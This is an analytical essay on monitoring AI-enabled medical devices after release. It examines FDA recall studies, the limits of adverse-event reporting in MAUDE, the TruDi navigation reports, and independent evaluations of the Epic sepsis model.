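To estimate an error rate after release, a company needs to know how many cases were checked closely enough to reveal any error. Twelve reported errors among 40,000 phone sessions might suggest a rate of 3 in 10,000. If reviewers had found the same twelve errors in a random sample of 400 sessions, the rate would be 3 in 100, and the full 40,000 would contain about 1,200 errors. A company that counts only complaints doesn't know how many cases were effectively checked, because patients rarely complain about errors they can't see.

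Monitoring also needs a stopping rule set before the results come in, because otherwise a company can explain away each bad month. In the eye-screening example, about 1% of the people the program cleared had the disease. If sensitivity fell from 92% to 75%, that share would rise to 3%. The clinics could agree to pause the program whenever the monthly check of 500 cleared people found a certain number of missed cases.

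| Pause if the check finds at least | Chance of a needless pause within a year | Chance of catching the fall within one month | Within two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 missed cases | about 30% | 93% | over 99% |
| 13 missed cases | about 2% | 74% | 93% |

The stricter rule would detect the fall sooner but would often stop a program that was working normally. That might be acceptable if a pause meant sending photographs to human readers for a week, but perhaps not if it meant no screening at all. Each month of delay in detecting the fall would leave about 340 more people with undetected disease than before it. The clinics could reduce that harm by keeping the photographs, rereading them after a pause and contacting the patients the program had missed.

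Finally, someone must have a duty to act when the results cross the limit. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well, but "that's not always happening". The company that sells a product is also badly placed to decide when to stop selling it. An outside reviewer could decide, or the limit could take effect automatically. Vara says its software does the latter by returning a clinic to full human reading.

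TEMPO should have a good denominator for routine outcomes such as blood pressure, because Medicare knows which patients are enrolled. For missed suicidal remarks, the denominator would depend on how many sessions clinicians review. The FDA invites companies to propose performance goals, but its notice requires neither those goals nor a limit at which use must stop. Medicare "may" remove an organisation that fails its standards, and the FDA can resume enforcing the law, but neither has to. If a company's reports were late or inconclusive, its product could stay in use until an official decided to end that use.

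## Does evidence before release predict recalls?

A regulator that accepts weaker evidence before release gives up more if stronger evidence would have prevented later failures. If well-tested products fail less often in use, a compulsory trial makes up for at least some of its cost. Otherwise, companies might do more good by spending the money on monitoring. Researchers have mostly studied this question by counting recalls, because the FDA publishes them and anyone can match them to particular devices.

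### What a recall records

Manufacturers start most medical device recalls. *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, covers 3,934 recalls from fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Manufacturers identified the problem in 96% of them, and the FDA identified it in the rest. The FDA can order a recall, but it has done so only four times, most recently in 1992.

The FDA grades recalls by how much harm the fault could do. About 9% of the recalls were Class I, meaning there is a reasonable probability that the device will cause serious injury or death. Another 88% were Class II, meaning that any harm is likely to be temporary or that serious harm is unlikely. Device classes are numbered the opposite way, with Class III the riskiest.

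A fault leads to a recall only if someone notices it and the company acts. In 2023 the FDA learned during an inspection that a company's warming blankets had burned patients and that the company hadn't reported the burns as required. The company began a recall in December 2024.

A high recall rate can mean bad products or good detection. Suppose 10 out of 100 AI devices have a serious fault, and their makers check carefully enough to find and recall eight of them. Among another 100 devices, 20 have a serious fault, but their makers find and recall only six. The second group has twice as many faulty devices but fewer recalls. Companies that run careful trials before release may also check more carefully afterwards, which would make testing before release look less useful than it is.

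### What goes wrong with recalled AI devices

The recall records for AI devices mostly describe faults that users could see. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 40 of 691 AI devices 113 times. They attributed 85 of the recalls to software, but much of this was ordinary trouble, such as a program that might bring up another patient when comparing scans. Other devices were recalled for short battery life, a faulty lock, or grease that left marks on images of the head.

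Lin and colleagues give an example for each of the 40 devices. Only one example describes software with low sensitivity that delayed diagnosis. Another device gave false negatives, but the cause was weak chemical reagents.

AI models may rarely misread scans badly enough to need a recall, but a device can also miss many patients without breaking the rules, and the FDA counts a correction as a recall only if the product broke them. IDx-DR missed 25 of the 198 people with more than mild disease in its trial and still met the trial's goals. If it missed the same share in ordinary clinics, it would be performing as the FDA expected when it authorised the device.

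The official categories for the causes of recalls don't help much either. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls of AI devices. Makers blamed software design for 42% and were still investigating another 23%. "Software design" could mean a model that overlooks small tumours or a program that displays an image upside down. Makers also analyse the causes themselves, and the FDA's role is to check that their reasoning makes sense.

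### Recalls of devices without reported validation

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Makers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), often more than once. Some recalls covered several devices, and counting each device separately gives 182 recall events.

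Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance. Many of the devices hadn't been on sale long enough to have a late recall, which inflates the early share. Allowing for this, the researchers estimated the chance of a first recall at 3.4% in the first year and 8.2% over five years. Early recalls therefore do seem common, as one would expect if some companies were releasing products with faults that more testing could have found.

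The researchers used the FDA's public summaries to sort devices into those with no reported clinical validation, those validated on past cases and those with a prospective trial. After adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, they found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices had a recall, for example, about 10% of the others would. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this difference.

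This result supports some kind of clinical validation, but not prospective trials in particular. Recalled devices averaged 1.9 recalls each with retrospective validation, 2.0 with prospective validation, and 3.4 with neither. These averages exclude devices that were never recalled, so they can't show which kind of validation makes a recall less likely. Lee and colleagues nevertheless suggest requiring prospective evaluation or issuing clearances that lapse if confirmatory data don't arrive. The drop in IDx-DR's performance between the laboratory and the clinic is a better argument for prospective testing than these recall figures.

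The type of company mattered more than validation. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push such companies to launch products too quickly.

Another possibility is that publicly traded companies have more customers. Suppose each hospital that uses a faulty program has a 1% chance of noticing the fault in a given year. The chance that at least one notices is about 3% with three hospitals and 95% with 300. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for the number of users, or for whether a device included hardware.

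### A weaker link after adjustment

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, took more of these differences into account. They used the 903 AI devices from the review that Hayes describes. Makers had recalled 43 of them. This list has only 47 fewer devices than Lee and colleagues' list, but 17 fewer recalled devices. Ren and colleagues' data end about three months earlier, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so the two teams may have matched recalls to devices differently. With so few recalls, such choices could easily affect the results.

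The table shows the simple recall rates and the model's estimate of the one-year risk for a typical device, defined here as a radiology product that combines software with hardware and has no reported safety problems.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled | Estimated one-year risk (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% | 3.7% (1.2–12.7%) |
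| None | 218 | 17 | 7.8% | 4.9% (1.6–16.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 | 7.2% | 5.4% (1.6–19.2%) |

Before adjustment, devices with a clinical study had a recall rate about a third that of the others. The gap is much smaller in the model, which adjusts for more than 30 other features. Devices with missing information had a hazard ratio of 1.39 compared with those that had a study, meaning that their estimated risk of recall at any given time was 39% higher. The 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk to more than three times the risk.

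Ren and colleagues counted a feature as raising the risk of recall if the estimated probability that it did was at least 80%. Requiring the whole 95% interval to lie above 1 would raise that threshold to about 97.5%. The looser rule is reasonable for finding leads to investigate, but with so many features, a few could meet it by chance. Missing information about whether a device had a study met the rule, but the paper doesn't list a confirmed lack of a study among the features that did. That is odd because, if studies prevent recalls, a confirmed lack of one should raise the risk more than missing information, since some devices with missing information presumably did have a study.

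However, the adjusted figure may understate the value of testing. The model pulls uncertain effects towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalls but can hide a real effect. It also adjusts for safety problems reported after release. If poor testing lets a fault through and users' reports of it lead to a recall, adjusting for those reports removes part of the effect that the researchers wanted to measure. The true difference could lie between the adjusted ratio and the threefold gap in the simple rates.

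A device with a "clinical study" didn't necessarily have a good one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, the earlier review that supplied the data, found any details of the study's design for only four of the 13 recalled devices that had one. Comparing all devices with a study to all those without one could hide a large benefit from the best studies.

Ren and colleagues found no safety signal for 22 of the 43 recalled devices in either database they searched, the FDA's MAUDE and a collection of makers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They searched by product and company name, so they may have missed some signals. But the result also fits GAO's finding that manufacturers usually identify the problem themselves. A regulator that relied on these databases might have had no warning of about half the recalls.

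Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, found some support for testing using adverse-event reports instead of recalls. They used a language model to read the FDA's summaries of 1,227 AI devices, then looked at how soon each device had its first report. Devices whose summaries mentioned clinical testing had a hazard ratio of 0.43 (0.24 to 0.75), meaning their first reports tended to come later or not at all. They call the analysis exploratory, and the language model agreed with human reviewers about clinical testing only 81% of the time. They also didn't adjust for how widely hospitals used each device, which affects how many reports it gets.

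### Scanners with AI inside

In Ren and colleagues' data, hardware predicted recalls much more clearly than clinical studies did. Makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware, such as a scanner with AI built in, but 2.1% of the standalone programs. After adjustment, the hazard ratio was 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66). A scanner can have a cracked handle or a faulty lock as well as a software error, so it has more ways to fail.

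This matters because a company that adds AI to a scanner may be less likely to report a clinical study of the AI. If so, devices without a study would be recalled more often even if the studies prevented no recalls, a problem statisticians call confounding. Suppose 2% of standalone programs and 12% of devices with hardware are recalled, whether or not they have a study. If a fifth of the devices with a study and half of those without one include hardware, their recall rates would be 4% and 7%.

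Hardware probably doesn't explain the whole gap in the simple rates, though. For it to do so, only about 5% of the devices with a study could include hardware, compared with about 57% of those without one. That would be a very uneven split, though Ren and colleagues don't publish the actual breakdown.

### Why approved devices have more recalls

*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found a higher recall rate among devices with premarket approval than among those with 510(k) clearance, even though approval requires much more evidence. The study followed 28,556 devices of all kinds that reached the US market between 2008 and 2017. By the end of 2019, makers had recalled 27.1% of the approved devices and 10.7% of the cleared ones. The hazard ratio for approved devices relative to cleared ones was 2.74 for any recall and 7.30 for a Class I recall.

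Trials almost certainly don't cause recalls. The FDA requires premarket approval for the riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, and these would probably have had even more recalls if companies could have sold them without a trial. The FDA also requires follow-up studies more often for these devices than for others, so their faults are more likely to be found.

Because they looked only at recalled products, earlier researchers often concluded that 510(k) devices were more dangerous. Dubin and colleagues found that 97% of recalled devices had come through 510(k), but so had 99% of all devices. Neither comparison shows what a trial would do for a particular device.

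The grade of a recall can also be a poor guide to how much harm a device caused. DePuy's ASR hip, which left some patients with long-term disability, received only a Class II recall. Dubin and colleagues contrast it with a surgical stapler, cleared the same year, that received a Class I recall but did much less damage to public health. Some products are never recalled. Bayer withdrew its Essure sterilisation implant without a recall, despite major concerns about its safety.

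AI devices appear to have fewer recalls than other devices. The last row of the table comes from *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, a July 2026 study that used all other 510(k) devices as its comparison group.

| Source | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 | 5.8% |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024 | 4.8% |
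| Lee and colleagues | 950 AI devices, checked in November 2024 | 6.3% |
| Dubin and colleagues | 28,246 devices with 510(k) clearance, 2008–2017 | 10.7% |
| *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* | 45,182 devices with 510(k) clearance outside plastic surgery, 2008–2023 | 11.4% |

These figures don't show that AI devices are safer. Most AI devices are newer, so they have had less time to be recalled, and most are standalone programs. They are also concentrated in radiology, which had a higher recall rate than orthopaedics in Dubin and colleagues' study (16.1% vs 10.7%).

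### Better and worse trials

Comparing devices that went through the same pathway is a fairer test of premarket evidence. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) compares 193 devices that received premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. Craven's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (2026) reports that by July 2025, 68 of them (35%) had a serious recall and 20 had a Class I recall.

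Devices with weaker main trials had more Class I recalls. The rate was 33.3% when the trial had no comparison group, 12.4% when it compared patients with a group from an earlier or later time, and 6.3% when it had a comparison group studied at the same time. This is some of the best evidence that trial quality matters, because all of these devices had to meet the same legal standard. But only 20 of the devices had a Class I recall, and the type of device may have determined which trials were practical. Few other features of the evidence were clearly linked to recalls, and Mooghali and colleagues conclude that evaluation before sale can't reliably predict safety afterwards.

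About 72% of the recalls had causes that predated the sale of the device, such as poor design. But these faults may have appeared too late for even better trials to catch. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval, whereas the median follow-up in the main trials was only six to nine months. An artificial hip that wears out after three years will look fine in a six-month trial. AI software is different because a missed tumour is an error on the first day. A company could find such errors without waiting years if it checked enough cases against reliable diagnoses.

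Serious recalls were more common among devices for which the FDA had required a follow-up study (40.0%) than among the others (22.6%). The FDA may have required these studies because the devices were riskier, or the studies may have uncovered faults that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, in which case the extra recalls are a sign that monitoring works.

Schmitt (2023), in *Higher recall risk for PMA-approved devices with supplements, study suggests*, reports that devices modified through supplements after approval had a roughly 30% higher risk of recall. If the changes caused the extra recalls, the finding supports the objection that a trial tests only one version of a product.

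### Predicates with a record of recalls

A regulator may be able to predict some failures from the recall history of a device's predicates, without asking for a new trial. The FDA allows companies to use predicates that have had Class I recalls. Devices cleared this way had 6.4 times the risk (3.6 to 11.4) of a later Class I recall as a matched group, according to *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023). Li and colleagues found that AI devices whose main predicate had a recall also tended to have adverse-event reports sooner (hazard ratio 6.49).

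The new device may have inherited the fault, or it may belong to a type that often fails, such as a pump that patients depend on to stay alive. A regulator has little need to know which explanation is right when deciding which applications to examine more closely, but would need to know before banning such predicates, because a company could cite a different predicate and leave the fault in place.

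Such a ban would probably also miss most failures. Between 2003 and 2018 the FDA cleared 35,176 devices whose predicates researchers could trace, and makers had recalled 11.4% of them by the end of 2020. The chance of a recall was 9.3 percentage points higher (2.8 to 15.8) for devices citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, but only 0.8% of the devices cited such predicates. If the FDA had refused these 280 or so devices, it would have kept out about 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices, along with some 220 that had no recall.

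Devices that cited more predicates, or more recent ones, had slightly more recalls. This is a reason for caution about AI devices, whose makers often cite a predicate that has been on the market for only a year or two. But the differences were only about one percentage point, so they are more useful for choosing which devices to examine closely than for deciding which to approve.

### A study that could settle the question

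The recall evidence supports asking for some clinical validation before release, but it can't show how many recalls that validation would prevent. It also provides almost no information about whether a full prospective trial is worth its extra cost, because Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 AI devices to registered trials. At a recall rate of 6%, we would expect about two recalls among them.

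A randomised experiment could answer the question. The FDA could choose a type of moderate-risk AI device, such as software that marks lung nodules, and continue to require tests on past cases from every applicant. It could also require half of the applicants, chosen at random, to run a prospective study before release. On average, the two groups would have similar hardware, customers and risks, so these couldn't explain a later difference in recalls. The researchers would need to track products that failed the extra study or that companies abandoned because of its cost, since the requirement might do most of its good, or its harm, by keeping products off the market.

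Recalls would be a poor measure of the result. Even if the extra study halved the recall rate from 6% to 3%, the experiment would need about 750 devices in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would therefore need about 1,500 devices of a single type, more than the 1,357 AI devices of every type that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Experts who don't know which group each product is in could instead recheck a random sample of its cases, including those it marked as normal.

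This audit would require far fewer products, because every product has an error rate but few are recalled. Suppose the software's sensitivity typically varies by about six percentage points between products, and the experts check 200 people with the disease for each product. Around 30 products per group would usually be enough to detect a five-point improvement. Finding those 200 people might mean rechecking thousands of scans, so the audit would be expensive, but it would count the missed patients that recalls leave out.

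Companies would object to losing a lottery that delayed them by months and perhaps cost them millions of dollars, and the FDA's duty to ask for the least burdensome evidence might rule the experiment out. It would be easier to introduce the extra requirement for one type of device at a time, in random order, and compare types that already had it with types that didn't have it yet. The FDA or a group of hospitals could also start by auditing products already in use, some with prior validation and some without. An audit would count errors directly instead of relying on recalls, though it wouldn't remove the confounding.

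## Do adverse-event reports reveal AI errors?

Monitoring an AI system after release limits harm only if it reveals failures. A regulator can then accept limited evidence at the start and correct its mistakes later; otherwise, that evidence may be all anyone ever gets. The main monitoring tool for medical devices in the US is MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse-event reports, according to RAPS. Companies in the TEMPO pilot must also collect data from real use, but only four products have joined so far.

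### How an error becomes a report

Suppose a program reads a chest scan, misses a small tumour and labels the scan normal. The FDA can learn of the mistake only if somebody notices it. The patient feels well, and when a later scan shows the tumour, her doctors have no particular reason to reopen the old one.

Doctors who reopen an old scan and find a missed tumour will report a software error only if they blame the software. The radiologist who signed the original report is easier to blame, and some small tumours are nearly impossible to see. It may also be unclear whether the software malfunctioned, since a program known to miss one tumour in ten is working as described when it misses one. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, point out a similar problem with software that predicts probabilities. If it gives a healthy patient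 an 80% chance of having a disease, nobody can tell from her case alone whether the prediction was bad. If it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly unreliable, but there is no single event to report.

Next, someone has to file a report. According to Ren and colleagues, manufacturers must do so by law, but health professionals report voluntarily. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health professionals. About 45% had come across an adverse event involving a device and about 17% had ever reported one, though results varied widely between surveys. More than 95% of the reports in MAUDE come from manufacturers, so most complaints that reach the FDA pass through the company that made the product.

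The company then has to describe the problem with a standard code. In FDA data on reports from April to August 2026, none of the 100 most common codes mentions AI. The code "Incorrect, Inadequate or Imprecise Result or Readings" would fit the missed tumour, but it would also fit a faulty glucose meter, and it appeared about 157,000 times. About 15,000 times, companies used a code meaning that no appropriate term was available.

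Finally, an analyst has to spot a pattern. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up with AI devices (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). One of its units had about 40 scientists assessing AI in medicine, and about 15 of them left or lost their jobs in early 2025. A government spokesperson said the FDA was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to AI as to other products.

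These losses compound. If people notice a tenth of the errors, blame the software for a quarter of those, and report a fifth of the ones they blame on it, one error in 200 reaches the FDA. If they notice only one error in 100, the figure falls to one in 2,000. Better forms and codes would help with the later steps, but not with errors that nobody noticed.

### Why reports can miss a rise in errors

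Suppose hospitals use a system a million times a year, and its error rate rises from 2.0% to 2.5%, causing 5,000 more errors a year. If one error in 200 reaches the FDA, reports rise from 100 to 125. At the old error rate, chance would produce that many reports in only about one year in 100, so a careful analyst should notice. If one error in 2,000 reaches the FDA, reports rise from 10 to about 12. But at the old error rate, there would be 12 or more reports in about three years out of ten.

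The analyst can interpret the rise from 100 to 125 only if she knows how often hospitals used the system, and MAUDE doesn't record that.

| What happened | Uses | Error rate | Share reported | Errors | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 1 in 200 | 20,000 | 100 |
| System gets worse | 1,000,000 | 2.5% | 1 in 200 | 25,000 | 125 |
| More hospitals use it | 1,250,000 | 2.0% | 1 in 200 | 25,000 | 125 |
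| Staff report more often | 1,000,000 | 2.0% | 1 in 160 | 20,000 | 125 |
| System gets worse, use falls | 800,000 | 2.5% | 1 in 200 | 20,000 | 100 |

The FDA would receive 125 reports in three of these situations, but the system would have got worse in only one of them. The system could also get worse while the number of reports stayed the same, if some hospitals stopped using it.

Regulators could fix part of this by requiring companies to state how many times customers have used each product, which many software companies could probably count automatically. But regulators still wouldn't know what share of errors people report, and that share can change quickly, for instance after a news story about the product.

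### What the reports about AI devices contain

Few AI devices have any adverse-event reports. Lin and colleagues linked 489 reports to 36 of the 691 devices in their study, or 5.2%. The reports described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. The other 655 devices may have worked well, hospitals may have rarely used them, or people may not have noticed or reported the devices' errors.

Makers had recalled 39% of the devices with an adverse-event report and 4% of those without one, so a regulator would be right to look more closely at a product that has reports. But 26 of the 40 recalled devices in the study had no linked report, and Ren and colleagues likewise found no safety signal for about half of the recalled devices they examined.

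Babic and colleagues matched the FDA's clearance files to MAUDE and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on AI devices cleared through 510(k). Of these, 594 involved just two products, one that identifies microbes in patients' samples and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues warn against concluding that these products are bad, because their makers may simply be more diligent about reporting. Some of the complaints also had little to do with AI. In one, a user of the glucose monitor had used expired test strips.

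Both reports of deaths concerned the glucose monitor. In one, a widow told the company that her husband had died, and the company later established that his death was unrelated to the device. In the other, a husband reported his wife's death but said she had many health problems, and nothing indicated that the monitor was involved. A researcher who counted only the entries marked "death" would have blamed the monitor for both.

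Another report describes a hospital patient whose HeartFlow analysis, a test for heart disease, was negative in January 2019. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. HeartFlow investigated and attributed the error to one of its analysts, not to the software. To its credit, the company reported the event, but the error surfaced only because the patient got worse and had another test.

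Many reports also lack basic facts. The event date was missing from 32% of reports on AI devices and 22% of reports on devices in general. The location was missing from all of the AI reports and 90% of reports in general. Location matters for AI because a program may work well in a large hospital but badly in a small clinic, and analysts can't see that pattern if nobody records where the errors happened.

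Stand-alone software rarely appears in MAUDE. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 reports under product codes for such software between 2015 and 2019, out of 5.1 million for all devices, or about one in 24,000. Software can't directly cause injuries such as burns or punctures, so its share should be small, but a share this small probably reflects underreporting as well as infrequent failures.

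Reports that do involve AI tend to describe problems that users can see. Macquarie University's *AI-enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes an analysis of 266 safety events from MAUDE, 82% of which involved trouble acquiring the data the AI needed. Another 11% involved problems with the device, including its algorithm. Algorithms may seldom fail, but a blurred image is also much easier to notice than a wrong reading of a clear one.

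Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on listed AI devices from 2021 to October 2025, and at least 115 of them mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One report alleged that a prenatal ultrasound program mislabelled fetal structures, a mistake that trained staff can see on the screen. Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

At least 16 other reports alleged that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause in only one case. It attributed some of the others to data display problems but declined to explain every case fully. Medtronic may well be right, but no one else can check using the public reports.

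### Late and bundled reports

Manufacturers must normally report an adverse event to the FDA within 30 days of learning about it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) summarises a study of 4.43 million manufacturer reports on all kinds of devices, which the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. The researchers compared the date each company said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

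| Time taken | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31–180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

BMJ Group says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline, but that figure includes reports without usable dates. About 600,000 reports were definitely late, or 16% of those with usable dates, including 1,004 reports of deaths. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the FDA could probably prevent many of them by enforcing the deadline against a few companies.

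The time limit for reporting also starts only when the company hears about an event. If a doctor takes two years to discover that the program missed a tumour, and the company reports it the week after she calls, the report is on time. In those two years, every hospital using the program could have repeated the mistake.

Some companies send the FDA summaries that combine several events. Kenner (2026) writes in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* that the agency said in 2019 it was ending one such programme to improve transparency, but continued the practice through unpublished exemptions. In 57% of the summaries examined in a November 2026 BMJ study that Kenner describes, the company reported an adverse event without identifying any problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which left nearly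 12,000 events uncounted.

The study covered devices in general, but bundling could affect AI too. Ren and colleagues list 552 of their 903 AI devices as eligible to report certain malfunctions in grouped summaries, though not necessarily under the same exemptions. Summaries suit common, well-understood faults, but they are less suitable for software whose faults nobody understands yet, because an analyst may need the details of each case to see what the cases share.

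In March 2026 the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) to replace its old databases. It said AEMS would replace MAUDE in May and publish device reports in real time instead of at intervals. CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* points out that it's unclear how anyone will check whether the reports are credible. Faster publication should help outside researchers, but it won't reveal errors that nobody reports.

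### The TruDi reports

The TruDi Navigation System helps surgeons see where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the system. TruDi had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that the agency has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to these reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. One surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients allegedly had strokes after an artery was damaged.

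Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It told Reuters there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between TruDi or its AI and the alleged injuries. The FDA also cautions that such reports can't establish blame by themselves, and that it sometimes receives several reports about the same incident.

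Reports rose from about three a year to about 25. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, that alone could explain the increase, but Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. Surgeons may also have become more willing to report problems once they knew the product contained AI.

Even if the newer version causes more injuries, the AI may not be the reason. Most of the reported injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. But Acclarent said the machine learning identified parts of the patient's anatomy and calculated a short path between two points. The reports don't show whether the AI also affected how the system tracked instruments, or whether the company changed something else in the same update.

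Integra's reply doesn't show that the product is safe, either. The company could help answer the question by publishing the number of operations with each version and the number of injuries it knows about. Independent engineers could also compare the instrument positions that TruDi displayed with scans or recordings from the operations, if these exist. The adverse-event reports can't show whether the AI made the operations more dangerous, even though TruDi should be an easy case for such reporting. A stroke after sinus surgery is hard to overlook, and the surgeon knows which device she was using.

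### How outsiders found the Epic sepsis model's errors

Independent researchers found the Epic Sepsis Model's errors without needing anyone to complain. Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 the researchers published the evaluation mentioned earlier, which checked the model's predictions against which patients had actually developed sepsis and found that it had missed two-thirds of them.

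*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also reports that only 12% of the model's alerts were correct. The model raised alerts for 18% of patients, so out of every 1,000 patients it would flag 180, of whom about 22 would have sepsis, and miss about 43 others who had it. Its AUROC was 0.63. AUROC measures how often a model scores a patient with the condition higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

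Other hospitals found similar problems. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with about 920,000 patients and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from its own tests at three sites. Results from outside evaluations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so a hospital couldn't assume that a good result elsewhere applied to its own patients.

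The results may have been poor because the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so she may learn little from an alert that depends on her order.

Adverse-event reports would probably not have revealed these errors, because staff got no sign of the patients the model missed and could ignore its false alerts. Epic also supplied the model as part of its health-record software, without FDA clearance, so any complaints might not have reached MAUDE.

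Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters, including emergency visits, at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors received alerts from the new version while the old one ran silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. For a fair comparison, they set each model's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

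| Measure across the four health systems | Original | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, though 74–87% of its alerts were still false at this threshold. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many more patients than expected, or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

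Hospitals kept using the old model after the problem was found. Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some of them may have found that it worked acceptably on their patients, but four years after the first evaluation, none was required to show this to keep using it.

### Looking for errors without waiting for complaints

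The sepsis evaluations are active surveillance, in which someone looks for errors instead of waiting for a complaint. An editorial published with the BMJ study of late reports argued that such work, using data from routine care, is essential and that MAUDE can usefully supplement it. However, some of the available methods would miss the failures that matter most here.

Repeating a benchmark can detect changes in the model but not in the patients it is used on. The first Epic model had fixed weights, so it would have scored the same on a benchmark every month, no matter how poorly it performed on new patients.

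A developer can also check whether similar patients get similar results. Babic and colleagues give the example of skin cancer software that reacts to the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it wrongly flags harmless moles more often on pale patients. Testers could look for such errors by comparing pairs of patients who differ only in ways that shouldn't matter. These comparisons can reveal an inconsistency, but they don't show how often it leads to a wrong diagnosis.

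Drift detection looks for changes in the software's inputs or outputs during use. Babic and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. The patients can change, as when a clinic starts to screen older people, or the relationship between the patients' data and their disease can change. A computer can detect some changes of the first kind automatically, but detecting the second kind usually requires data on which patients actually had the disease.

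Checking only the software's outputs can miss a serious decline in its accuracy. Suppose a clinic scans 10,000 people a month, of whom 100 have a disease. The software flags 90 of those and wrongly flags 495 healthy people, 585 in total. If its sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it will miss twice as many patients, 20 instead of 10. But the total number of flags will fall only from 585 to 575, and that total often varies by more than 20 by chance.

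Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report to the FDA every three months on changes in training data and in the conditions of use, information that MAUDE doesn't collect. They didn't test the idea, and they acknowledge that patients can change without the manufacturer knowing. Quarterly reporting would work best if manufacturers were also required to look for changes they don't know about.

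Outcome registries solve part of this problem by linking each result to what later happened to the patient. A cancer registry could identify every woman diagnosed within two years of being cleared by the software. This covers all patients, not just a sample, and adds little work for clinics once the records are linked. But it is slow, and if the developer updates the software every three months, the version under study will be eight updates out of date when the two years end.

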